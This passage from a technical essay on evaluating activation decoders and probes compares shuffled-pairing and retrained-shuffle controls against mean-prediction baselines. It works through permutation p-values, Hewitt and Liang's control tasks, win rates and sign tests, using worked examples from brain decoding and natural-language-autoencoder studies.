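Suppose the targets are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the decoder predicts 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The predictions rise with the targets but are too high on average and too close together. The targets have a variance of 2 and the predictions a variance of 0.5. The squared offset is 4 and the covariance is 1.

The matched error is $0.5 + 2 + 4 - 2 = 4.5$. Predicting the mean, which is 0, gives an error of 2. The 20 mismatched pairs have an average error of 7. The decoder thus beats the shuffle by 2.5 and loses to the mean by 2.5. The table shows the effect of subtracting the offset of 2 from every prediction and then stretching the predictions away from zero.

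| Predictions | Matched error | Mean's error | Mismatched error | Shuffle margin | Margin over mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 | 32 | 2 | 57 | 25 | −30 |

Removing the offset takes the decoder from clearly worse than the mean prediction to clearly better, while the shuffle margin stays at 2.5. The perfect decoder, in the third row, has a mismatched error of 5 rather than 4 (twice the mean prediction's error of 2) because the correction for self-pairs is large with only five examples. The predictions in the last row are five times too large, and their shuffle margin is five times that of the perfect decoder. Raw shuffle margins are therefore a poor way to compare decoders, since exaggerating the predictions is enough to increase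 them.

Dividing by the mismatched error helps. For unit vectors, squared error is $2 - 2\cos$, so the corrected cosine above can also be written as

$$\tilde r = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{matched}}}{E_{\text{mismatched}}}.$$

The first two rows of the table score 0.36 and 0.83 on this measure, the perfect decoder scores 1, and the exaggerated one scores 0.44. If we include the self-pairs, the ratio becomes $2C/(V_p + V_y + b^2)$. For single numbers, this is the concordance correlation coefficient, which statisticians use to check whether two measurements of the same thing agree. Unlike the ordinary correlation, which is 1 in every row of the table, it falls when the predictions are offset from the targets or have a different spread.

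The formula has the same form as FVE, but with the mismatched error in the denominator in place of the mean's error. That denominator is larger, so the score looks better. For a decoder with no offset and the same spread as its targets, over many rows,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 2\tilde r - 1.$$

A corrected score of 0.5 then corresponds to an FVE of zero, which is no better than predicting the mean. If the centred vectors behind Dingeto's 0.84 meet these conditions, that score corresponds to an FVE of about 0.68. This is a good result, but a reader who mistook 0.84 for an FVE would think the remaining error was half as large as it is.

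Fitting a straight line from predictions to targets on validation rows can often correct an offset or a wrong scale. With the best line, the FVE equals $\rho^2$, so a decoder with any real correlation can beat the mean. This correction is reasonable for showing that an activation carries information about a quantity, but not for showing that the decoder's raw outputs are accurate, because users will see the uncorrected values.

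### Why the best constant is the stricter baseline

The ordering in the table also holds for other scores. If the decoder gave the same prediction for every row, its score would be the average of that prediction's scores against every target. The floor over all pairs is the mean of these averages across all the decoder's predictions, so at least one prediction, used as a constant answer, would match or beat the floor, and so would the best possible constant.

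In the earlier example, where 80% of reviews are positive, suppose the sentiment probe also answers "positive" 80% of the time. Its predictions would then match shuffled targets in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. A probe with 75% accuracy would beat this shuffled baseline by seven points but score five points below always answering "positive".

The mean itself can be a very weak constant for scores other than squared error.

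### Image decoders and the mean image

Published results from brain decoding show both effects. Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *STSBENCH*, recorded 2,244 neurons in MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas of the macaque brain, while the monkeys watched short video clips. They trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct the first frame of each clip from the neurons' firing rates. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on existing recordings from V4, an area more involved in shape and colour, made while monkeys viewed photographs. They also trained two simpler decoders, a linear map and a small convolutional network, to minimise squared error.

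Two measures score the images. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a logarithmic measure of squared error, where higher is better and an increase of 3 roughly halves the error. LPIPS compares the images' features inside a pretrained vision network and is meant to track how similar the images look to people, with lower scores being better. The table gives the V4 results, with the PSNR converted to an approximate squared error relative to the mean image.

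| Prediction (V4) | PSNR | Squared error relative to mean image | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean image | 12.192 | 1.00 | 0.912 |
| "Shuffled" | 9.333 | 1.93 | 0.690 |
| Linear decoder | 13.313 | 0.77 | 0.920 |
| Convolutional decoder | 12.821 | 0.87 | 0.954 |
| Diffusion model | 10.631 | 1.43 | 0.589 |

The diffusion model's PSNR corresponds to a squared error about 26% below that of the "Shuffled" row but 43% above that of the mean image. This is probably because $V_p$ in the derivation is large, since a diffusion model produces sharp, varied images even when the evidence is weak. If its images varied as much as real ones and had the same average, a correlation of about 0.28 would produce this result, and it would need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean. The linear and convolutional decoders do better on squared error because they were trained on it, which favours blurred, less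 varied images when the evidence is weak.

LPIPS reverses the order. The diffusion model is now the best of the five, while the linear and convolutional decoders score worse than the mean image and far worse than "Shuffled", even though their images come from the correct neural recordings. This is probably because LPIPS penalizes blur heavily. The mean image is also blurred, so it is an easy baseline to beat. By the argument about constants, at least one sharp photograph should score about 0.690 or better when used as the prediction for every row.

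The "Shuffled" row is also a different control from the one described in this section. It compares real test images with other real test images, and Trepka and colleagues use it to estimate the score of an image generator that has no access to the neurons. This is effectively the error of a perfect decoder whose reconstructions are paired with the wrong images. Its squared error should therefore be about twice that of the mean image, and the ratio is 1.93. For MT and MST, the ratio is only about 1.4. Averaging PSNR over images instead of averaging the errors can shift the ratio, as can a mean image that doesn't match the test set's average. Finding the linear decoder's own shuffled score would require pairing its blurred reconstructions with the wrong photographs. That score might well be worse than 0.920, which would give the decoder a positive shuffle margin on LPIPS after all.

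The results for MT and MST are easier to interpret. The diffusion model's PSNR is 14.161, compared with 11.335 for the mean image and 9.848 for "Shuffled". Its LPIPS is 0.668, compared with 0.873 for the mean image and 0.751 for "Shuffled". The model beats both baselines on both measures, which is much stronger evidence that the reconstructions depend on the neural activity than beating either baseline alone.

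Another test in the study shows how much the choice of error measure matters. Trepka and colleagues trained a version of the diffusion model to reconstruct whole clips, then compared the main direction of motion in each clip with the direction in its reconstruction. The average cosine was 0.438, far above the 0.0485 achieved by always predicting one direction taken from the training clips. But a cosine of 0.438 is equivalent to a squared error of 1.12 between unit vectors. When directions are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is a vector near zero, and predicting it gives a squared error of about 1. The reconstructions contain information about motion but still have a higher squared error than the mean, because each predicted direction is a full-length vector.

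### When a language model does the scoring

The shuffle is especially useful when a language model judges the output, since the judge may guess correctly from its instructions alone. *Reading Between the Dots* tests for this. In its simplest task, a model has to compute a sum, such as the atomic number of silicon plus 62, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The decoder has to recover the first number, which never appears in the text.

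For each dot and each layer in the upper half of the model, the method converts the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It subtracts each token's average probability over all examples, sums the differences over dots and layers, and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives only this list and guesses the number the model was working with, along with up to ten alternatives.

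Subtracting the average serves much the same purpose as centring. On a harder task with two hidden numbers, it raised the accuracy of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 73.8% to 82.4%. But it can also remove part of the answer. When counting numbers replaced the dots, numerals became common in every example, and subtracting the average lowered Haiku's accuracy over ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%.

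When Haiku receives another example's list on the one-number task with ten dots, its first-guess score falls from 74.6% to 0.6%, the drop mentioned in the first section. Sonnet's falls from 84.3% to 0.6%. The floor rises with the number of guesses, so a ten-guess score should be compared with a ten-guess floor. Over ten guesses, Haiku's score falls from 96.6% to 4.3% and Sonnet's from 98.9% to 4.9%.

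The floor is so low because the hidden numbers are atomic numbers, ages at death and other quantities with many possible values. A wrong list rarely points to the right number by accident. No single number is likely to be correct for more than a small share of examples, so the best constant would also score poorly. The two baselines should therefore be close, unlike those for the image decoders.

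Still, the 74-point margin doesn't show that the judge read the number directly from the list. If a list contains the word "Neptune" and fragments of element names, a judge may be able to work out an atomic number that isn't there. Shuffling removes both the number and these clues, so both contribute to the margin.

A finer control in the same study separates them, using the task with two elements, where the judge must name both atomic numbers. The control keeps each example's own list but replaces the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet's accuracy falls from 82.3% to 39.2% on DeepSeek V3, and from 90.0% to 28.2% on a second model, Kimi K2. With lists from other examples, its accuracy on this task was 0% for both models. So in a sizable minority of cases, the judge could name both numbers without seeing either, presumably from the element names. The names also matter when the correct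 numbers are present. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, Sonnet scored 36.4% on DeepSeek V3, hardly better than the 35.2% they got by taking the top two numbers.

The study's algebra task gives the judge no information of this kind, because its prompts contain only nonsense variable names and random numbers. Over 1,824 examples, the hidden value is among the top five numbers 94.8% of the time without a judge, and among Sonnet's top five guesses 95.6% of the time. A derangement lowers these figures to 1.3% and 1.6%. Almost all of the margin here must come from numbers the decoder found in the activations.

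## Retraining the decoder on shuffled targets

The other kind of shuffle trains a fresh decoder on randomly reassigned targets and scores it on held-out rows with their correct targets.

### Running the control

The new decoder needs the same architecture and settings as the real one. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) runs this control on a linear probe whose target is a vector of probabilities over the hidden states of a random process. The shuffle changes only which activation is paired with which vector, so the targets keep their mean and spread. The new probe uses the same number of principal components as the real one and the same ridge penalty (which limits overfitting by penalizing large weights).

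If the researcher tuned the settings on the real targets, "the same settings" could mean the tuned values or the same tuning procedure. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains classifiers on language-model states to detect how evidence bears on a causal question. In one of its tests, it repeats the search for the best regularization penalty within every shuffle. This is safer because a penalty tuned on real targets is probably too weak for random ones, so a control that keeps it will overfit and be easier to beat.

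Shuffling also needs to preserve the grouping of related rows. In the same study, several rows share a scenario, and each row has one of four labels. Each scenario gets its own random renaming of the four labels, applied to all its rows, so rows that shared a label still share one afterwards. Shuffling the rows one by one would treat related rows as independent, and the control scores would usually vary too little from one shuffle to the next.

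### What the decoder learns from noise

After the shuffle, a target $y'$ is unrelated to its activation $h$, but the targets still have mean $m$ and variance $V_y$. The expected squared error of any decoder $f$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y' - f(h)\rVert^2 = V_y + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(h) - m\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is zero only if the decoder outputs $m$ for every activation. With ample data, the decoder therefore learns to predict the mean, and its error on the held-out rows is about $V_y$. Under another error measure, it learns the best constant for that measure.

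With too little data, the decoder fits accidental patterns in the shuffled targets and does worse than the mean. For ordinary linear regression with $d$ inputs and $n$ training rows, the held-out error is roughly

$$V_y\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

if the activations are normally distributed. With 1,000 inputs and 2,000 rows, this is about twice the error of the mean prediction, an FVE of −1. With 100,000 rows, it is only 1% higher.

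This makes the control misleadingly easy to beat in small datasets. Suppose the best linear decoder would explain 30% of the variance. The regression fitted on 2,000 rows with correct targets then has an error of about $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ times $V_y$. It beats the shuffled control by a wide margin, but its FVE is −0.4, so predicting the mean would be more accurate.

### When retraining adds something

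In a sound pipeline with plenty of data, a decoder retrained on shuffled targets gives nearly the same output as the mean prediction, but it takes more compute and adds slight noise. Retraining is more useful when nobody knows what score chance would produce. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, uses measures that can't be negative, so even unrelated data score above zero. For its classifiers, the reference level is the average score after refitting on shuffled labels.

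Retraining also shows how much of a score comes from selection on the test data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on correctness labels for medical questions and tests them on four styles of wording. It reports AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488. Taking the best layer for each combination of four models and four styles raised the average to 0.557, and the highest score was 0.622.

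A constant prediction has an AUROC of 0.5 and involves no choice of layer, so comparing against it would not have revealed this inflation. The effect can be large in small test sets. With 100 test rows, half of them positive, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 32 independent probes would score about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. The probes trained on correct labels in the medical study scored 0.710 to 0.770, well above the best shuffled result.

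Some leaks also raise the control's score, so a high control score can reveal them. For example, a text decoder might receive the correct preceding words during the test. A decoder trained on shuffled pairs would receive them too, and could predict the next word well while ignoring the activation.

Retraining doesn't detect every leak. If the training data contain a copy of a test row, the shuffle gives that copy a new target. A decoder that looks up the copy then returns the wrong answer, so the control stays near chance even though the same lookup inflated the real score.

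The control also can't distinguish the intended signal from something correlated with it. The medical study concludes from its low control scores that the probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states", but those scores don't rule out spurious structure. If correct answers tended to be shorter, the probe could use length, and the control scores would still be low because shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with correctness.

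### The permutation test

A single shuffled run can score above chance by luck. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on shuffled labels stay below 0.56, where chance is 0.5. The smallest task has 320 prompts, so the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.028, and a score of 0.56 would be only about two standard deviations above chance.

A permutation test repeats the shuffle and counts how often the control does at least as well as the real decoder. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled runs do, the p-value is

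$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

If the activations and targets are unrelated, the correct assignment of targets is one more random assignment. The real run is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the $m$ shuffled runs, and the probability that at most $b$ shuffled runs score as well or better is $(1+b)/(1+m)$. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Many researchers report $b/m$ instead of $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is wrong. With 20 shuffles, a decoder that recovers no content still beats every shuffled run once in 21 attempts on average, and $b/m$ then gives a p-value of zero. Rejecting whenever $b/m$ is at most 0.05 also includes cases where one shuffled run beats the real one, so the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%. *Exact testing with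 random permutations* (2014) gives the formal proofs and points out that the correct formula is a plain proportion if the original order counts as one of the permutations.

The error grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would change those zeros. A researcher who tests 32 layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by 32 needs at least 639 shuffles per layer before any layer can pass. It is simpler to record the best score across layers in each shuffled run and compare these scores with the best real score across layers, which needs only one test.

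*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to probes on a model of brain recordings, with 100 shuffles per task. The table gives three of its results. In the first two, the shuffle moves each participant's label as a unit, and in the third it rearranges labels within each participant.

| Analysis | Real AUROC | Shuffled AUROC (mean ± SD) | p-value |
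|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |
| Labels shuffled within each person | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |

Nine of the 100 shuffled runs did at least as well as the real AUROC of 0.670, so that score is weaker evidence than it looks. The other two results both have the lowest p-value that 100 shuffles can give, 1/101, but the first real score is about three standard deviations above its control mean and the last is about 29. Reporting the control's mean and spread makes this difference visible.

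The study adds that its tests do not rule out every kind of leakage or confounding. A small p-value shows only that the score depends on the labels. The association may be weak or may come from something other than the disease.

For a large decoder, retraining time usually determines whether this test is practical. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, which would take about four weeks for an NLA that needs a day and a half of reinforcement learning each time. The same formula applies to shuffled pairings, which take almost no compute but test only the finished decoder's predictions.

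### Control tasks and selectivity

Consistent random labels can measure the lookup that ordinary retraining misses. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared in the training and test data. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as the 45 real ones.

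A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag. Its maximum accuracy is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus whatever it gets right by guessing the rest. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have got much more of its accuracy by memorising words. A much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. If Hewitt and Liang had shuffled the tags separately for each occurrence of a word, the probe could not have memorised anything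 that helped on the test data, and they would not have seen this difference.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

That explanation suggests that selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a part-of-speech control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods when the model's weights were random. A probe's ability to memorise therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's size. Low selectivity may reflect activations that identify each word clearly rather than a fault in the probe.

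Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task itself. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. A probe's success on the control task is weak evidence of how it handles a task that depends on context.

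Selectivity is still useful as a warning about memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much of the real score came from memorising, because a probe that can memorise may still use something else on the real task. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo identified the word that each word grammatically depends on with 92.3% accuracy, but scored 93.0% on the control. Its selectivity was therefore negative, which doesn't mean that ELMo's activations contain no grammatical information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. A probe that uses a correlated property could be just as selective.

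### Controls for position in a chain of thought

A probe can exploit position as well as word identity, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts control tasks to position. The study copies an activation from a model's written reasoning into a second run in which the model must answer immediately. A linear probe then predicts from the activation whether that second run gives the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, which creates the position shortcut mentioned in the first section.

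The study trains two controls for each of 25 tasks. The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate. The table shows the average AUROC at the layers the study uses for its main results.

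| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control measures how well the probe can detect position and memorise a label for it. A probe that identified every position perfectly could score 1, so the score of 0.615 means this probe can only partly detect position. The within-position control measures how much position helps with the real labels. Its scores are lower because even perfect knowledge of the position gives only the average success rate at that position.

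The within-position control is the better test for the position shortcut. Position alone raises the probe's score from 0.5 to about 0.55 on Llama, while the real probe reaches 0.836, a selectivity of 0.284. All 50 probes beat this control, though Qwen's probe scored only 0.524 on the Causal Judgement task, with a selectivity of 0.042.

The control also does not rule out a probe that only recognises easy questions. Some questions may be easy enough that activations from almost anywhere in their reasoning lead to the right answer. Shuffling labels across questions removes any link between label and difficulty, so such a probe would comfortably beat the control. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

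He and colleagues use a similar restricted shuffle when they probe the rows of a model's output matrix for word categories such as animals. They shuffle the category labels only among tokens with similar properties, including frequency and length, to test whether those properties explain the probe's accuracy.

### A memorisation control that scored above zero

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use shuffled targets to check whether their decoders are too flexible. In image networks, they train decoders to take a layer's output for a small patch of its input and reconstruct that patch. The score is one minus the ratio of squared error to patch variance. Their main decoder is linear, and they also test versions with an added hidden layer up to 16 times as wide as the layer's output.

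Before running the check, the researchers required that the shuffled control score below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases. Only 58% of the 60 cases passed. The average control score was 0.107 with a hidden layer four times the output's width and 0.124 with one 16 times its width. They interpreted this as memorisation.

The result is odd, because memorising shuffled targets should lower a held-out score. If the score is a true FVE, the control should score at or slightly below zero. The variance in the denominator may have been computed around a single average for all the entries of a patch. Differences between the entries' means would then add to the variance, and predicting each entry's own mean would score above zero. In that case, much of the 0.107 would come from mean prediction rather than memorisation, though this wouldn't explain why the score rises with width. Scoring the mean patch with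 the same formula would show how much of the control's score comes from mean prediction.

This problem affects the study's main comparison less. The comparison subtracts the score for a layer with random weights from the score for the trained layer. Both scores use the same patches and the same variance, so a constant offset cancels. The linear and widest decoders agreed on the sign of the difference in 18 of 20 cases, with a median change of 0.010. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore report results from the linear decoder and treat effects smaller than about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

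### One shared control for several world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a shared control probe on the simulator's true states with shuffled targets. They report each real probe's absolute error as a percentage of the control's error, so a probe at 100% does no better than the control.

Most position errors were between 0 and 7% of the control's, and velocity errors between 3 and 22%. If the probe's and control's errors have similarly shaped distributions, 22% of the absolute error is about 5% of the squared error, which would correspond to an FVE of about 0.95. Even the worst of these velocity probes therefore recovered most of the variation.

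Errors were about 130% for two models that received only one video frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show how fast the cart and pole are moving, so a probe with nothing to decode should score about 100%. The excess is probably overfitting. The real probes take 192 or 512 numbers as input, while the shared control takes only the five that describe the cart and pole. A control trained on each model's own activations could have overfit just as easily, and might have scored about as badly as the real probe.

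A model could have a low decoding error and still predict the future poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each world model predict its future activations from a sequence of actions, then used FVE to compare the predictions with the activations the model computed from the observations. For TD-MPC2, a world model trained to control the cart from video, the velocity error was 11% of the control's, but the FVE of its predictions was only 0.30 after ten steps.

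Probing and prediction test different parts of the model. The probe takes an activation computed from real observations as input, so it can show that the model has encoded the cart's speed. Predicting the next activation requires a separate learned component, which the probe does not use. In a simulation with no learned world model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding exact and added noise to the dynamics. Decoding remained perfect while the controller's performance fell.

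## Counting the rows on which the decoder wins

An average margin doesn't show how the gain is spread over the rows. Suppose a decoder's error averages 0.04 below the baseline's over 100 rows. The error might be 0.04 lower on every row, or 1 lower on five rows and 0.01 higher on the other 95, which gives almost the same average. On a new activation, the first decoder will probably beat the baseline, while the second will usually do slightly worse than it.

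The win rate is the share of rows on which the decoder's error is lower than the baseline's. It is 100% for the even gain and 5% for the uneven one. The win rate is especially useful with squared error on activations, where a few very long vectors can determine the average.

A decoder can also have a high win rate but a negative average margin. One that wins 90 rows by 0.01 and loses 10 by 0.5 has a win rate of 90% and an average margin of −0.041, so it makes sense to report both.

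### Wins in the five-row example

In the earlier five-row example, the predictions rise with the targets but are 2 too high on average and too close together. The table gives the squared errors for each row. The last column is the average squared error between each prediction and the other four targets.

| Target | Prediction | Decoder's error | Mean's error | Average mismatched error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
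| −2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 9.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13.5 |

The decoder beats the mean on one of the five rows and beats its own average mismatched error on three. Subtracting the offset of 2 from every prediction changes its errors to 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1. It then beats the mean on four rows and ties on the middle one, where both predict the target exactly. It also beats its average mismatched error on all five rows. The offset changes which rows the decoder wins but not the average shuffle margin.

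The rows a decoder wins also depend on whether the shuffle replaces the targets or the predictions. The table compares each prediction with other targets, and the decoder wins on targets 0, 1 and 2. If we instead compare each target with other predictions, it wins on −2, −1 and 0. The mismatched error averages 7 over all pairs either way. For an NLA, we can compare each reconstruction with other activations or each activation with other reconstructions. Anyone reporting a win rate should state which comparison they used.

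### What chance looks like

If a decoder's predictions are unrelated to the targets, it wins about half the rows against one randomly chosen wrong target, ignoring ties, because each prediction is as likely to be closer to the wrong target as to the right one.

The 50% figure doesn't apply when each row is compared with its average mismatched error. A few large squared errors pull the average up, so most rows fall below it. If the targets are normally distributed numbers and the decoder always predicts their mean, it beats its average mismatched error on about 68% of rows. In the five-row example, always answering 0 wins on three rows, as many as the decoder with the offset. It is safer to draw one wrong target per row, count the wins, and average the win rate over many draws.

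Against the mean, an uninformative decoder usually wins fewer than half the rows. For single numbers, it wins only when the target lies beyond the halfway point between the mean and the prediction, and with a symmetric distribution fewer than half the targets do. If predictions and targets are independent and normally distributed with the same mean, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets, the expected win rate is

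$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{2}.$$

When the target is a single number, an uninformative decoder beats the mean on about 35% of rows if its predictions vary as much as the targets, and on 48% if they vary a tenth as much. When the target is a vector with a hundred independent entries and the predictions vary as much as the targets, the decoder practically never beats the mean, because a random vector almost never points close enough to the target's direction.

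Skewed targets can reverse this. The targets 1, 2 and 9 have a mean of 4, and always answering 2 beats the mean on two of the three rows. So wins against the mean have no fixed chance level, at 50% or any other number. We can find the chance level for a particular decoder by re-pairing its predictions with random targets and counting the wins against the mean each time, then use the permutation p-value from the previous section. For the five-row decoder without its offset, the five correct pairs contain four wins and one tie, compared with four wins and four ties among the 20 mismatched pairs.

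### Ties, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test

Exact ties are very rare with cosines, as Denamganaï notes, but common when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a probe classifies 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, with 85% accuracy. It is right on ten negative reviews and wrong on five positive ones, so compared with always answering "positive", it has ten wins, five losses and 85 ties. Its win rate is 10% if ties count as losses and 52.5% if each counts as half a win. Either method is acceptable, but readers can interpret the win rate only if the report also gives the number of ties.

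The sign test drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would do as well. With $w$ wins in $n$ untied rows, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of at least 60 wins in 100 rows would be 0.028. The probability of at least ten wins in 15, the probe's result, would be 0.15, so an advantage of five percentage points in accuracy over 100 reviews could easily be luck.

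A 50% win rate is the right chance level when each row has one randomly chosen wrong target. When the baseline is the mean prediction, the sign test shows only whether the decoder does better on most rows, so a decoder can fail it badly and still have recovered some content.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each win or loss. It subtracts the decoder's error from the baseline's on every row, ranks these differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With the mean as the baseline, the differences in the table above are −5, −5.25, −4, −1.25 and 3. The only positive difference is the second smallest in size, so the positive ranks add up to 2 out of a possible 15, compared with an average of 7.5 by chance. A single very large gain can't dominate the result, because it counts only as the top rank.

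The Wilcoxon test assumes that without a real effect, the differences would be symmetric around zero. This holds when each row uses one random wrong target, since swapping the right and wrong targets would only flip the sign of the difference. It fails when the comparison is with the average mismatched error, for the same reason that a constant prediction wins 68% of rows. With enough rows, the test would show a constant prediction significantly beating its own shuffle.

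### Rows from the same document

Both tests treat the rows as independent. Activations from neighbouring tokens in one document are often similar, so a decoder that wins on one will probably win on the next.

Suppose a test set has ten activations from each of 100 documents, and wins within a document have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 rows then give about as much information as 182 independent rows, since $1000/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 182$. A win rate of 55% is 3.2 standard errors above one half if we treat the rows as independent, but only about 1.4 once we allow for the correlation.

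The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. We draw 100 documents at random with replacement, keep all the rows of each one, compute the win rate, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these win rates is an approximate confidence interval. A simpler check is to compute one win rate per document and compare these 100 numbers with the chance level.

Denamganaï resamples conversations to get an interval of 47.1% to 72.8% around the 60.2% rate at which true accounts beat rivals with one false claim. Each of the 35 conversations had up to eight rivals. The standard error would be about 3 points with 280 independent comparisons and about 8 points with 35. The reported standard error is 6.7 points, which is closer to 8, so the additional rivals in each conversation added only a little information.

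Resampling doesn't give a useful interval when the decoder wins every comparison. The true accounts won all 320 comparisons with accounts from other conversations, so every resample also gives 100%, and the interval has no width. When no failures are observed in $n$ trials, a common rule of thumb is to use $3/n$ as the upper limit on the failure rate. This is about 1% if the 320 comparisons are independent, but 7.5% if we count only the 40 conversations they came from.

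### Open NLAs on maths problems

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, tests publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer school competition problems without writing out any reasoning. The NLAs described and reconstructed the activation at the last token before the answer. The baseline was the average direction of these activations across the problems, scaled to length one.

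As the post points out, this baseline is slightly easier to beat than the raw mean. The difference is small when the activations are very similar. With a mean of length 0.95, the difference is less than 3% of the squared error.

Only Qwen's NLA had a higher average error than this baseline at the layer it was trained on. One possible reason was that the problems were too hard for Qwen, leaving little for the NLA to describe. A follow-up analysis tested this on the 39 problems that Qwen had answered correctly among the 123 easiest. The NLA's reconstructions beat the normalised mean on only 10 of them. So few wins would be unlikely if the NLA and the mean were equally likely to win each row (two-sided sign test, p of about 0.003), so the NLA really was worse than the mean on most of these problems.

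Yet the reconstructions did distinguish between problems. The post's charts include two other errors, which for a perfect NLA would be just above 1 and just below 2 times the baseline's. We would expect these values from giving every problem the average reconstruction and from giving each problem another problem's reconstruction, respectively. For Qwen, both errors were higher than the error of the correctly matched reconstructions.

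An offset shared by all the reconstructions could explain both results, because the covariance derivation shows that it hurts the NLA only in the comparison with the mean. The follow-up tested this by subtracting the average reconstruction from each one, adding the average activation, and rescaling to length one. The corrected reconstructions beat the baseline on more than 75% of the activations. Leaving the scored problem out of the averages, or estimating them from only half the problems, made little difference.

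The 10 wins come from the 39 problems Qwen got right, but the corrected analysis appears to cover all 123, so the correction may not be the only reason the win rate rose from 26% to more than 75%. I doubt that the change of problems explains the improvement, because the added problems are ones Qwen got wrong, which would probably make the NLA's task harder. Repeating the corrected count on the 39 problems would show how much the correction contributes.

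The offset has to come from other rows, as the follow-up's test of a more flexible correction shows. It searched for the constant vector that minimized the error when added to the reconstructions. Every reconstruction beat the baseline when the vector was fitted to the same problems it was scored on. When it was fitted to the other 122 problems instead, the average error was 2.05 times the baseline's, far worse than with no correction. The vector has 3,584 adjustable entries, far more than the number of problems used to fit it.

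The result is different when the post changes only one number in a problem, the price per can in a question about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. The baseline is now the average direction over these variants, and all three NLAs have a higher error than this baseline. Qwen's reconstructions fit their own variants no better than the average reconstruction does. Gemma's fit better than the average reconstruction, while Llama's fit only slightly better than it but clearly better than mismatched reconstructions.

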